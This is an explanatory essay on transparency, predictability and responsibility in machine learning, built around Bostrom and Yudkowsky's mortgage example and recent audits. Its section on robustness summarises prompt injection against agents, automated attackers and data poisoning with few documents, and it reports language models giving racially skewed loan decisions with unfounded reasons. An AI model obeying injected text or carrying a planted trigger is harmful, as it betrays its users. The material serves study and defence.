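# Transparency, predictability and responsibility in machine learning: the ethical issues

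## How learned systems become hard to read, foresee and answer for

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs in which people supply examples and a computer derives a rule from them. Banks use these systems to score loan applicants, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and carmakers to steer cars. Companies also use them to run agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running programs or using websites. Nobody wrote the rules these systems follow, and this raises three ethical issues. Transparency is the degree to which people can find out how and why a system reached an output. Predictability is the degree to which they can foresee what it will do. Responsibility concerns which person or body an outcome can rightly be attributed to. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky included all three in an early list of requirements for AI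 systems that take over social tasks, and much of the later argument about machine learning, in philosophy and in court, is about these issues.

### Written rules and trained weights

A programmer might write a rule for a bank that approves a car loan if the applicant's yearly income is at least four times the yearly repayments and the applicant has missed no payment in the past two years. A rejected applicant can ask which of the two conditions she failed. A lawyer can ask whether two years is a fair window, and the programmer can lower the income requirement from four times the repayments to three.

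A bank that uses machine learning starts with records, say 200,000 past loans, each with thirty facts about the borrower and a note of whether the borrower repaid. The bank feeds the facts about each borrower, as numbers, into a neural network made of layers of small arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The last unit outputs a number between 0 and 1, which the bank treats as the chance of repayment.

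At the start, the weights are random and the outputs useless. In each training step, the computer measures the error between its output for a past loan and what the borrower did. It then works out whether raising each weight a little would increase or reduce the error, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Each weight w becomes w − η · ∂E/∂w, where E is the error, ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η is a small step size. After millions of steps, the outputs match the records well and, if training has worked, also predict well what new applicants will do.

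The bank then owns a long table of numbers. No entry in it stands for "missed payments", and no line of code contains the rule. The programmers' code describes the training procedure, and much the same code could train a network to recognise birds. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the company's staff design the rules for training its language models but not the particular behaviours that result, and training produces a web of billions of weights that "no human can easily decipher".

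An experiment in the same publication gives some idea of how much work it takes to find a learned rule inside a network. In the programming language Python, a piece of quoted text must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. A programmer could write that rule in one line. To find it in a network, the researchers trained special language models in which they forced nearly all the weights to zero, so that each unit connects to a few dozen others instead of the usual thousands. Then they removed everything the task did not need. This left a small circuit with two units that detect a quotation mark and distinguish single from double, and one operation that looks back to the opening mark and copies its type to the end. The circuit could do the task without the rest of the model, and the model failed when the researchers deleted this small circuit's few connections,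 which is good evidence that they had found the rule itself. People can therefore sometimes read a learned rule, but these models are much smaller than commercial ones, large parts of them remain unexplained, and at a given size a model becomes less capable as more of its weights are set to zero.

Most interpretability research (research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings) deals with ordinary, tangled networks. Researchers analyse a network's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing an input. Activations differ for every applicant, while the weights stay fixed after training.

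A probe is a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, that researchers fit to activations to test whether they contain certain information. For example, researchers might run 5,000 applications through the bank's network and check whether a weighted sum of the activations distinguishes renters from homeowners, even though the application form has no question about this. If it does, the activations contain that information, but the network's output may not depend on it.

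A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites each list of activations as a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero. In the notation of *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), it turns the activations h into a code z = f(W<sub>e</sub>h + b<sub>e</sub>) and rebuilds an approximation ĥ = g(W<sub>d</sub>z + b<sub>d</sub>). Training pushes ĥ towards h while keeping most of z at zero. Researchers then try to interpret each entry of z, called a "feature", by finding the inputs that make it largest or by altering it and watching what the model does.

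A probe can find only properties that researchers choose to look for, while an autoencoder can produce candidate features that nobody named beforehand. Autoencoders have no clear advantage when researchers already know what they want to find. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which autoencoder features did not consistently beat simple linear methods at detecting known properties.

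### Where opacity comes from

In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell separated three causes of opacity, the lack of transparency. The first is deliberate secrecy. The bank could show applicants its two-condition rule but withholds it, perhaps to keep it from competitors. The second is lack of technical expertise, which makes the same rule opaque to an applicant who has the program but cannot read code. The third is complexity beyond human reading, where a skilled engineer with access to every weight still cannot tell why the network refused this applicant. A court order can end secrecy and a hired expert can make up for missing expertise, but with a large network the order would only give the expert a table of a billion numbers. Coeckelbergh (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* that even the makers, who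 know in general how the statistical process works, do not know how it arrived at a particular decision about a particular person.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, build on Burrell and distinguish systems that are opaque in practice from systems that are opaque in principle. People could understand a system of the first kind given enough time and skill, but it has too many weights to work through, or the developer retrains it every few months and the version under review is obsolete before the review ends. No human is in a position to understand a system of the second kind at all. Wood and Rebera put virtually every system trained on large datasets in both classes. The claim about practice is hard to dispute. They base the claim about principle on the fact that such a system has formed part of its own program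 without a person necessarily overseeing the process, but this reason seems insufficient. Nobody supervised the formation of the quotation-mark circuit either, and researchers were able to interpret it afterwards. How much of a large network can be interpreted in the same way is still an open empirical question.

### Predicting the average and predicting the case

Suppose the bank's network misjudges 5 applicants in every 100. It will misjudge about 50 of the next 1,000, and if the errors are independent of one another, the number will fall between roughly 36 and 64 in 95% of such batches. The bank can use that estimate to decide how much money to set aside. Ms Okafor, one of the 1,000 applicants, learns very little from it because she wants to know whether the network will misjudge her.

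Two networks with the same error rate can also differ greatly in how predictable their errors are. One might get exactly the 50 applicants who became self-employed within the past year wrong, so the bank can send those files to a human instead. Another might make 50 errors with no pattern anyone can find.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures reliability separately from accuracy, using agents that ran on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent attempted every task five times. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², and its overall consistency score is the average across tasks. Two agents can therefore have the same 80% success rate but different scores. An agent that always solves the same four tasks out of five scores 1, while one that solves every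 task in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models. Overall reliability, which also includes robustness and predictability, improved only a little over two years, while accuracy climbed. The reliability gains were moderate on 26 customer-service tasks and barely visible on 165 more open-ended tasks involving web browsing and files. These tasks cover a narrow range of work, and each set was tested with only one agent design.

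The same team asked the agents to rate their confidence after each task. Recent models had improved noticeably on calibration, which means that tasks rated 80% succeed about 80% of the time. They had also improved on discrimination, which means that successes get higher ratings than failures, but only on the customer-service tasks. On the open-ended tasks, some of the newest models did worse. A model that gives every task a 90% rating and succeeds nine times in ten is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help identify its failures. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, yet be unacceptable when it works alone.

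*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) described this contrast in language models. Developers could forecast a model's average error over a broad range of text from regularities known as scaling laws, but its specific capabilities and outputs still surprised them. Even the average is predictable only under certain conditions. The range of 36 to 64 above, for example, assumed independent errors. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports on copies of 13 language models making choices in groups. When the copies chose independently, the share picking each option hardly varied from one group to the next. Social influence made the shares less predictable for every model, and stronger influence made them even less predictable for 12 of the 13.

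Even when people can read a rule, they may not be able to predict what it will do. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) cites a well-known result in computer science that for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. A simple illustration is the rule that halves a number if it is even, otherwise triples it and adds one, and repeats until it reaches 1. A child can follow this rule, but the number of steps is hard to guess from the starting number. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps, while starting from 27 takes 111.

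### Causing, answering, taking blame and paying

If the network wrongly refuses Ms Okafor and she loses her job because she has no car, the question of who is responsible can mean several things. Philosophers disagree about how to divide up these meanings. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* compares a scheme with four senses of "responsibility" to another with three. For machine learning, the most important distinction is between causing a harm and being answerable, blameworthy or liable for it.

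Causing a harm means only contributing to it, which does not settle whether someone is to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. The clerk who submitted Ms Okafor's form is in much the same position.

Answerability is the duty to explain and justify an outcome to those it affects. Coeckelbergh objects that discussions of responsibility focus on the person who acts and neglect the person affected, who may rightly ask why. A banker who cannot explain a refusal of credit fails in this duty to the applicant, even if the refusal was sound. In Coeckelbergh's view the duty falls on human beings, who can draw on explanations produced by software but still owe the applicant one of their own.

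Philosophers since Aristotle have held that blame requires both control and knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition. John presses a button, which starts a treadmill, and Mary, who was standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, it seems wrong to blame him, because he did not know what he was doing. (If somebody had shoved his hand against it, he would have lacked control.) But most philosophers accept ignorance as an excuse only when the ignorance is itself blameless, and John may have thrown away the instruction booklet or failed to read the warning sign above the button. Philosophers disagree about how far back to look. On the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's strict view, John's ignorance is his fault only if it results from something he did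 knowing it was wrong, which would excuse many careless people. Others ask only whether he could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

Machine learning makes both conditions, knowledge and control, harder to meet. Aristotle lists the instrument among the things a person may be ignorant of, and Coeckelbergh applies this to anyone who bases a decision on a system they do not understand, since in a sense they do not know what they are doing. Control is lost when a system acts too fast for any supervisor to step in, as in automated trading. When someone should be responsible for a harm but nobody meets the conditions, the philosopher Andreas Matthias calls this a responsibility gap. However, Wood and Rebera note that using an unpredictable system may itself be negligent if the user can foresee that its unpredictability is likely to lead to danger. The bank knew that some files would go wrong, even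 though it could not have known that Ms Okafor's would be one of them.

Blame is also harder to assign when many people contribute to a system, a problem that predates machine learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts the case of the Therac-25, a radiation machine controlled by hand-coded software that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and analysts found it hard to blame any single person.

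Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm, with or without fault. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* sets out the philosopher Joel Feinberg's analysis, on which people are at fault for a harm if their conduct caused it, if they intentionally or negligently made harm inappropriately likely, and if the harm was of the kind their conduct had made likely. Under strict liability, which governs some products, the victim does not have to show fault. Under such a rule the bank would have to compensate Ms Okafor even if no one there had done anything wrong. The same entry reports the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's warning to keep accountability distinct from the duty to compensate, since a payment can settle a claim without anyone examining who did what.

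### Each property without the others

A hypothetical online fund makes small loans using ten lines of code published by an anonymous programmer. The code draws a random number from electrical noise and grants the loan if the number is even. It runs on a public network where no one, including the programmer, can stop or change it. Anyone can read how the program decides, but no one can predict its next decision, and a rejected applicant has no one to appeal to.

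If a sealed neural network replaces the ten lines, applicants who have compared thousands of past results can predict its answer in every case, but they don't know what in the network produces that answer or why. The fund is now predictable but no longer transparent, and there is still no one responsible for its decisions.

In the final case, a licensed bank takes over the fund and runs it on a large network that it retrains every night, so neither staff nor applicants can explain or foresee a refusal. The bank's director signs a binding promise to compensate every applicant who is wrongly refused. This provides responsibility without transparency or predictability, but only in the form of liability. The director still cannot explain the refusal to an applicant, and it would be hard to blame the director for an error that no one could have expected, unless the fault lay in running such a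 fund at all.

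## The list of requirements proposed by Bostrom and Yudkowsky

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed their list of requirements in *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (2014), a handbook chapter that had circulated as a draft since 2011. The list appears in the first section, which covers systems that do a single job. The second section, on general systems, complicates the list, and later sections deal with the moral status of machines and with AI more intelligent than people.

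### The mortgage story

The chapter opens with a bank that uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues the bank for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because the algorithm has no information about race, which was part of the bank's reason for using it. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling steadily. Of ten real applicants whom a panel of human judges considers equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones.

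This test does not require access to the program. If five of the ten applicants are white and five are black, an algorithm that picks five at random will pick the five white applicants once in 252 tests on average. Coincidence is therefore an unlikely explanation for that result, but the test does not identify the cause. The panel may have missed a real difference between the applicants, or the algorithm may rely on a proxy variable, a permitted input that carries information about a forbidden one.

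Bostrom and Yudkowsky think it may be nearly impossible to find the cause if the algorithm is a complicated neural network or the product of a genetic algorithm, which develops rules by random variation and selection. They expect an auditor to do better with a decision tree or a Bayesian network. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, such as whether the applicant earns more than $60,000, that ends in an answer. A Bayesian network is a diagram showing which facts affect the probability of others. In their story, the auditor of such a system might discover that it uses the addresses of applicants who were born or used to live in mostly poor areas.

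Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right that small decision trees are easy to inspect. An auditor can follow an application through five questions and see that the fourth, about a former address, led to the refusal. But a tree with 40,000 branches is about as hard to understand as a large network, and many tree-based systems add up the outputs of hundreds of trees. Even a short, readable tree does not show that an address is a proxy for race, because it contains only postcodes and the auditor has to look up who lives there. Researchers can now read some rules inside small neural networks, such as the quotation-mark circuit, and can run the ten-applicant test on networks they cannot read at all. They have since audited real language models on mortgage files in a similar way.

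### Requirements that come with the job

In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's view, designing a robot arm that does not crush people is no more morally fraught than designing a flame-retardant sofa. It poses new programming problems but no new ethical ones. The mortgage algorithm is different because it does mental work with a social dimension that people used to do, so it "inherits the social requirements".

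This argument assumes, without saying so, that the duties of a job still apply when software does it. A loan officer has to predict who will repay, but she also has to do things like give a reason for a refusal and apply the same standard from month to month. If she has these duties because of what a refusal does to applicants, they remain when the bank replaces her with software, but they may lapse if she has them only because she is human. For example, a rule against handling a cousin's application guards against family loyalty, which software doesn't have.

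The requirement to give reasons passes this test. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine someone with a seemingly excellent loan application whom every bank in the world refuses, and nobody can find out why, even in principle. The reason may be that the applicant's first name is common among people who don't pay their debts. Without knowing the reason, the applicant cannot correct a mistake or improve the application, and the same would be true if a loan officer had refused without giving a reason.

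It is less clear how much transparency the job requires. A loan officer gives applicants a reason, which may be false or incomplete, and they cannot inspect her brain to check it. Requiring algorithms to be "transparent to inspection" therefore holds them to a stricter standard than the officer. One defence is that the bank can question the officer, compare her answer with her other files and dismiss her if she lied. Her colleagues can also judge her reasons fairly well because they think in similar ways. None of these checks works on a neural network, and inspection would compensate for their absence. On this reading, software that takes over a job must serve the same purpose as the original requirement, but possibly in a different way.

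Bostrom and Yudkowsky's full list is responsibility, transparency, auditability, incorruptibility, predictability and "a tendency to not make innocent victims scream with helpless frustration". They call it a small sample, and complain that a machine learning journal considering how an algorithm scales up to more computers may not mention any of these criteria.

### Precedent

Bostrom and Yudkowsky want algorithms with social functions to be predictable "to those they govern". They explain why with the legal principle of *stare decisis*, which binds judges to follow past decisions where possible. People can write contracts only if they know how the courts will enforce them. An engineer may still find the principle baffling, since it ties the future to the past even when someone has thought of a better rule. For Bostrom and Yudkowsky, though, the legal system has to be stable enough for citizens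 to plan, and does not necessarily have to produce the best possible society.

Requiring predictability could make a bank's lending decisions less accurate. Suppose a couple save for two years to reach a 15% deposit because the bank has been approving people like them at 15%. The bank then retrains its algorithm, which becomes slightly more accurate but now in effect requires 20%. By the standard of precedent, the couple have a complaint even if the new rule is better, and the bank may have a reason to keep the less accurate algorithm. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which sets out a research field of that name, goes further, arguing that developers should prioritize predictability over performance.

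Precedent also works partly because judges publish their reasons, so a lawyer can apply an old ruling to a case that differs from it. A network's past answers come without reasons, so applicants have no reasoning to apply to an unusual case.

### The official who prefers to blame the machine

Another requirement is that people can find someone to hold responsible. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether the programmers or the users take the blame when an AI system fails. Citing Philip Howard's 1994 book *The Death of Common Sense*, they observe that modern bureaucrats often hide behind procedures that spread responsibility so widely that no one person is to blame for the resulting catastrophes. They add that bureaucrats could hide even better behind the verdict of a provably impartial computer.

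Giving the official a way to overrule the machine does not solve this. Suppose a system recommends refusing a disability claim, and the official thinks the recommendation is wrong with probability q. If she wrongly overrules it, her superiors blame her personally, and the harm to her career is B. If she wrongly follows it, she can blame the system, and the harm to her is a smaller amount, b. Overruling is in her interest only when qb > (1 − q)B, or q/(1 − q) > B/b. If B is nine times b, she will overrule the refusal only if she is more than 90% sure that it is a mistake, so she will let it stand even if she considers it 80% likely to be wrong.

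Automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's results without enough scrutiny, can make the problem worse. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among the concerns in the International AI Safety Report, a large review of research on AI risks. But the career incentive affects even officials who do not trust the machine at all, so teaching them scepticism would not remove it. Their employer would have to change that incentive, for example by reviewing the refusals they let stand as strictly as the ones they overrule. In Matthias's responsibility gap, nobody meets the conditions for blame, but here the official does, because she knows the refusal is probably wrong and can stop it.

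Technical research has helped with only part of this. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, describes watermarks and other tools that help investigators trace an output to the model that produced it, though people can remove or forge watermarks fairly easily. Tracing a refusal letter to a model does not identify who decided to rely on the model.

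### Predicting Deep Blue's wins but not its moves

In the chapter's second section, Bostrom and Yudkowsky turn to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can work across many fields as people do. They begin with the example of a toaster. Its designer imagines how bread will react to the heating element, but if somebody puts cloth in the toaster, the cloth may catch fire. Engineers who build a nuclear reactor also imagine specific events, such as a failing valve, and design the reactor so that none of them is catastrophic.

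Even Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, does not fit this pattern. Chess has far too many positions for its programmers to have stored a move for each. If they had somehow entered the move they thought best in every position, Deep Blue would have played no better than they did and would have lost. To build a machine that played better than they could, they had to give up predicting its moves. They still had good reason to be confident that those moves would tend to lead to a win.

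A general system would work in thousands of settings, including some that no human has yet met, so its makers could not list the safe actions in advance. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that the makers would have to specify good behaviour by its results, for instance as actions whose consequences do not harm people. This is possible only if the system itself works out the consequences of its actions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare the makers to an engineer who does not know how his airplane will fly, perhaps by flapping its wings, but promises that the design is very safe. They admit that this is an unenviable position, but find it hard to see what other guarantee there could be. The promise is credible only if the engineer can examine the design and confirm that the system is looking for solutions people would call ethical. Since the makers of a general system cannot check its behaviour in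 every setting, they must verify "what the system is trying to do". In 2025 researchers tested a check of this kind by asking whether auditors could find a hidden aim in a language model.

This approach is harder than the chess example suggests. The rules of chess define a win exactly, and Deep Blue's programmers could let it play and count its wins. Harm to people has no comparable definition, and a system's good behaviour in familiar settings is weaker evidence of how it will behave in a setting that nobody has seen.

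The chapter's first section, which demands predictability, also seems to conflict with the second, which accepts that a system's specific behaviour may be unpredictable "even if the programmers do everything right". The two are compatible for passengers in a driverless car, who don't need to foresee every lane change as long as they know whether the car will get them there safely. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* likewise aims to predict results such as performance and safety, because predicting every step is impractical and may be undesirable when people want outputs they could not have produced themselves.

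The same publication describes six imaginary driving systems, each with an average score of 62.5%. One system's performance depends on how winding the road is, and another's on how thick the fog is, so a simple formula can predict how either will do on a particular trip. The performance of two others follows a much more complex pattern, if any. Although the averages are equal, it is much easier to know when not to use the first two systems. This kind of prediction is more useful than the one Deep Blue's programmers had, because it applies to a single trip and not just to a general tendency to succeed.

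For a mortgage applicant, unlike a passenger, the bank's decision is itself the result that matters. Even with a well-founded guarantee that the bank's decisions will turn out well for society, she would know nothing more about her own application. The parties to a lawsuit likewise depend on the particular judgment. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, note that the problem of unpredictability covers correct outcomes as well as incorrect ones. Deep Blue's best moves were both correct and unpredictable, and such unpredictability, though welcome in chess, is undesirable in a judge's decisions.

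A general system could therefore meet the second section's standard but not the first's. Its makers could satisfy both by having it follow fixed, public rules for decisions that directly govern someone, and leaving it free of such rules otherwise. Bostrom and Yudkowsky doubt that anyone can write such rules for everything a general system does, but people have long written them for a few acts, such as refusing a loan.

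### The list in later codes of principles

In the following years, researchers, companies and governments wrote many codes of principles for AI. Most of them include transparency and responsibility, but few list predictability as a separate principle.

Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues (2016) wrote *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* for the research community Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML). Their five principles are responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness. They reject the official's excuse, saying that "The algorithm did it" is not acceptable and that every company should appoint a person to put harm right. An article on the principles, excerpted by The Living Library, explains that this person needs the authority to act quickly and that the responsibility principle is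 not about legal responsibility. Victims would then have someone to turn to, but the career incentives of an official who lets a wrong refusal stand would not change.

Under the principle of auditability, companies would give third parties technical access and terms of use that permit testing, so outsiders could run something like the ten-applicant test without a lawsuit. Diakopoulos and colleagues also ask how a company can do this without opening its system to manipulation, so they recognise that transparency and robustness can conflict. Their principle of accuracy, under which developers should record sources of error so that people can understand the expected and worst-case results, comes closest to predictability. This would help a bank forecast its losses but would not help an applicant foresee her own result.

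The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference in California. Two of the 23 principles concern transparency. One is that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. The other is that any AI involved in a judicial decision should provide an explanation that a competent human authority can check. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) objected that these were much too narrow, because many actions of advanced systems will be too complex and subtle for people to notice, and people won't ask for an explanation of a harm they haven't noticed.

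The Asilomar principles are vaguer about responsibility than those of Diakopoulos and colleagues. They describe designers and builders as "stakeholders in the moral implications" of their systems, but do not identify a particular person whom a victim could approach. Another principle calls for assurance that the goals and behaviour of highly autonomous systems align with human values, much as Bostrom and Yudkowsky's second section does. The principles also include security against hacking, but not predictability.

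Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found eleven principles in 84 AI ethics documents. Transparency appeared in more than 85% of the documents, justice in 81%, responsibility and the avoidance of harm in 71% each, and privacy in 56%. Predictability is not among the eleven, although predictable AI is mentioned as one way to protect people's freedom and autonomy. A review of 116 documents for the Council of Europe (2020) found no principle common to all of them. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022) sorted the contents of 200 documents into 17 groups of principles. None of these is predictability, and the nearest combines reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness. The paper also found that 98% of the documents offer guidelines with no legal force.

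These counts depend on the categories chosen by researchers, who may count a call for predictable systems under reliability or safety. Doing so blurs the difference between predicting how a system will behave on average and predicting what it will do in a particular case.

People who build AI systems seem to worry about predictability more than people who write codes of ethics. In the interviews for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), predictability was one of the main concerns all the respondents shared. One described removing functions from a system to make it more predictable, after which it produced fewer unexplained results. Four also saw attacks by outsiders as a source of unpredictable behaviour.

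### Robustness against manipulation

Bostrom and Yudkowsky illustrate manipulation with a machine that scans airline luggage for bombs. An attacker might search for a shape that stops the machine from recognising a pistol placed next to it in a suitcase. They note that robustness against such attacks is nearly the defining criterion in information security but did not often appear in machine learning journals.

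A low error rate does not protect against this. A scanner that misses one pistol in a thousand works well as long as the misses are accidental. If they all happen when an object of a particular shape is next to the pistol, a smuggler who knows the shape will get through every time.

In 2013, between the chapter's draft and its publication, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel it. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. One common explanation is that a network adds up many values, so a tiny change to each can produce a large change in the total. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's scanner example also proved realistic. In *X-Adv* (2023), a detector's score for recognising prohibited items in X-ray images fell by up to 60% when the luggage also contained objects designed to cause detection errors.

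An attacker can manipulate a language model with ordinary words. In a prompt injection, the attacker supplies text that gets the model to ignore its safeguards or its user's instructions. This is especially dangerous with agents, which may come across the text in a web page or an email and act on it. Developers try to prevent this with adversarial training, in which they create attacks and train the model to resist them.

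Bengio and colleagues found that the success rates developers report for prompt injection had been falling, but that attackers with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. If the attempts are independent, each one succeeds only about 6.7% of the time (1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5), but the chance that at least one of fifty attempts succeeds is about 97%. A model that resists 93% of attacks therefore offers little protection against an attacker who can automate them, though it may seem safe to a user who tries only a few.

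Attackers can now do this. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) reports on an automated attacker that targeted nine models on two sets of tasks. On one set, it succeeded within ten attempts in about half of cases on average, but the rate varied widely between models: it was 93.3% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 3.3% against Claude Opus 4.5. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes another automated attacker, which also succeeded against models it had not trained on, and concludes that the leading models are still not robust enough for secure use in the real world.

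It is unclear why some models resist so much better than others. *Agent Against Agent* found that more capable models were generally more robust within OpenAI's GPT family. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, also sees a slight trend but attributes the large improvements to companies' deliberate investment, for example in separate programs that flag harmful exchanges. A correlation within one company's models cannot show which explanation is right, because a newer model may benefit from both greater capability and more safety work.

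OpenAI's recent work supports the case for investment. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, 2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained against a varied population of defending models, using about as much computing power as some of its largest runs of that type of training. The attacker reliably broke OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5 and found more successful attacks than human testers did. OpenAI then used it to train GPT-5.6, its most robust model against prompt injection at the time. Robustness against manipulation, a criterion that machine learning journals seldom mentioned in 2011, was the purpose of this training run, the largest for safety on record.

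However, Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on a larger collection of attacks left agents easier to hijack when many of the attacks repeated one another. The size of a company's collection is therefore a poor guide to how well its models will resist a new attack.

Attackers can also tamper with a model before anyone uses it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data made a model produce unwanted outputs in response to particular prompts. Some studies suggest that such attacks take few resources whatever the model's size. Defending a model may take far more resources than attacking it.

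Every known defence has weaknesses, so developers combine several across training, the finished product and monitoring after release. If three defences each stop 80% of attacks and fail independently, only 0.8% of attacks get past all three. But an attacker who can keep trying will look for attacks that all three miss, and if the defences share a weakness, the proportion that gets through could be much closer to 20%.

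## The mortgage example tested on real language models

Since 2024, researchers have tested language models, which can read a loan file and recommend a decision, in much the same way as in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's mortgage example. Others have studied millions of real lending decisions, and a few have looked inside models for the cause of any bias.

### How a postcode can stand in for race

Suppose 1,000 black people and 1,000 white people apply to a bank in a city with two districts, North and South. South is home to 800 of the black applicants and 200 of the white applicants. Repayment depends only on savings: 95% of people with savings repay their loans, compared with 75% of people without. Whatever their race, 80% of applicants in North have savings, and 40% of applicants in South do. The application form asks for a postcode but not for race or savings.

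A network trained on past loans learns that 91% of borrowers in North repay (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 75%) and 83% in South do (0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 75%). If the bank lends to anyone whose chance of repayment is at least 85%, it approves everyone in North and nobody in South. So 80% of the white applicants get a loan, compared with 20% of the black applicants.

Applicants with savings are all equally likely to repay, but the bank doesn't treat them equally. Of the 720 white applicants with savings, 640 live in North and get a loan, which is 89%. Of the 480 black applicants with savings, only 160 do, which is 33%. The bank can't justify this difference by risk, even though the network is right about both districts. The postcode works as a proxy variable for race, although nobody intended it to. Deleting it from the form would help only if no other answer, such as the name of a school, revealed the district.

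The application form has no field for race, so an auditor has to test this network through the postcode. She can take a file from South and change only the postcode to North. If the decision changes, the postcode caused it. Economists have long run this kind of test, called a matched-pair audit, on employers by sending out identical résumés under different names. It is easier with a language model, which can process the same file twice without the first run affecting the second.

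### An audit of 8,373 pairs

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, ran a matched-pair audit on four open language models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. One was a version of Meta's Llama that its developers had trained further on financial material. The researchers started from real home loan applications that lenders in five US states had refused in 2023, all from neighbourhoods with many black, Hispanic or Asian residents. For 8,373 of these applications, they found a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with nearly the same income level.

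Each model then judged every application twice, once in its real location and once in the white neighbourhood. The applicant's income, loan amount, debts and ratio of loan to property value stayed the same. The only two lines that changed were the neighbourhood's income relative to the metropolitan area and the percentage of its residents who belonged to a minority. The four models, each given four sets of instructions, made 267,936 decisions in total.

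Without any instruction about fairness, three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often than the white-neighbourhood version. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York. Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of these applications with their real location but 34.0% when the location was changed to a white neighbourhood, a gap of 20.6 percentage points before rounding.

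Mistral-7B refused the two versions at almost the same rate, so it would have passed an audit that counted only refusals. But the models also had to choose reasons for each refusal from the nine standard codes that US lenders report, such as "collateral" and "other". Among the New York applications that Mistral refused in both versions, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons when the neighbourhood was Hispanic and 2.56 when it was white. It chose "other" for 51.3% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions and 7.7% of the white-neighbourhood versions.

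Some of the extra reasons had no basis in the file. In the same group of neighbourhoods, Llama-3.1-8B listed collateral as a reason in 39.7% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions and 25.4% of the white-neighbourhood versions, although the ratio of loan to property value was identical. The finance model listed credit history more often for black neighbourhoods in Georgia (52.6% against 45.9%), although the file contained no credit history. The real lender had not given most of the extra reasons.

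The two neighbourhood lines almost certainly changed the answers, because nothing else differed and the models ran without randomness. The design is less informative about subtle proxies, because a line giving the percentage of minority residents comes much closer to stating the applicant's likely race than an address does. The matched neighbourhoods could also differ slightly in income, which may account for part of the gap. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the files lacked credit scores, savings and employment history. The models may therefore have relied more on the neighbourhood than they would have with a full file.

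### Stating the applicant's race

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, used larger commercial models and, in their main experiment, stated the applicant's race in the file. They made six versions of each of 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022, listing the applicant as black or white with a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for black applicants and recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for them. Listing an applicant as black lowered the approval rate about as much as taking 120 points off a white applicant's credit score. The gap was wider for applicants with low scores.

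The racial gap in approvals varied widely between models. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, an earlier version of the study, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) report that GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 74% of white applicants and 42% of black applicants, while GPT-4 approved 87% of both. But all eight models, including GPT-4, recommended higher interest rates for black applicants. An audit of approvals alone would have missed this, as well as Mistral's reasons.

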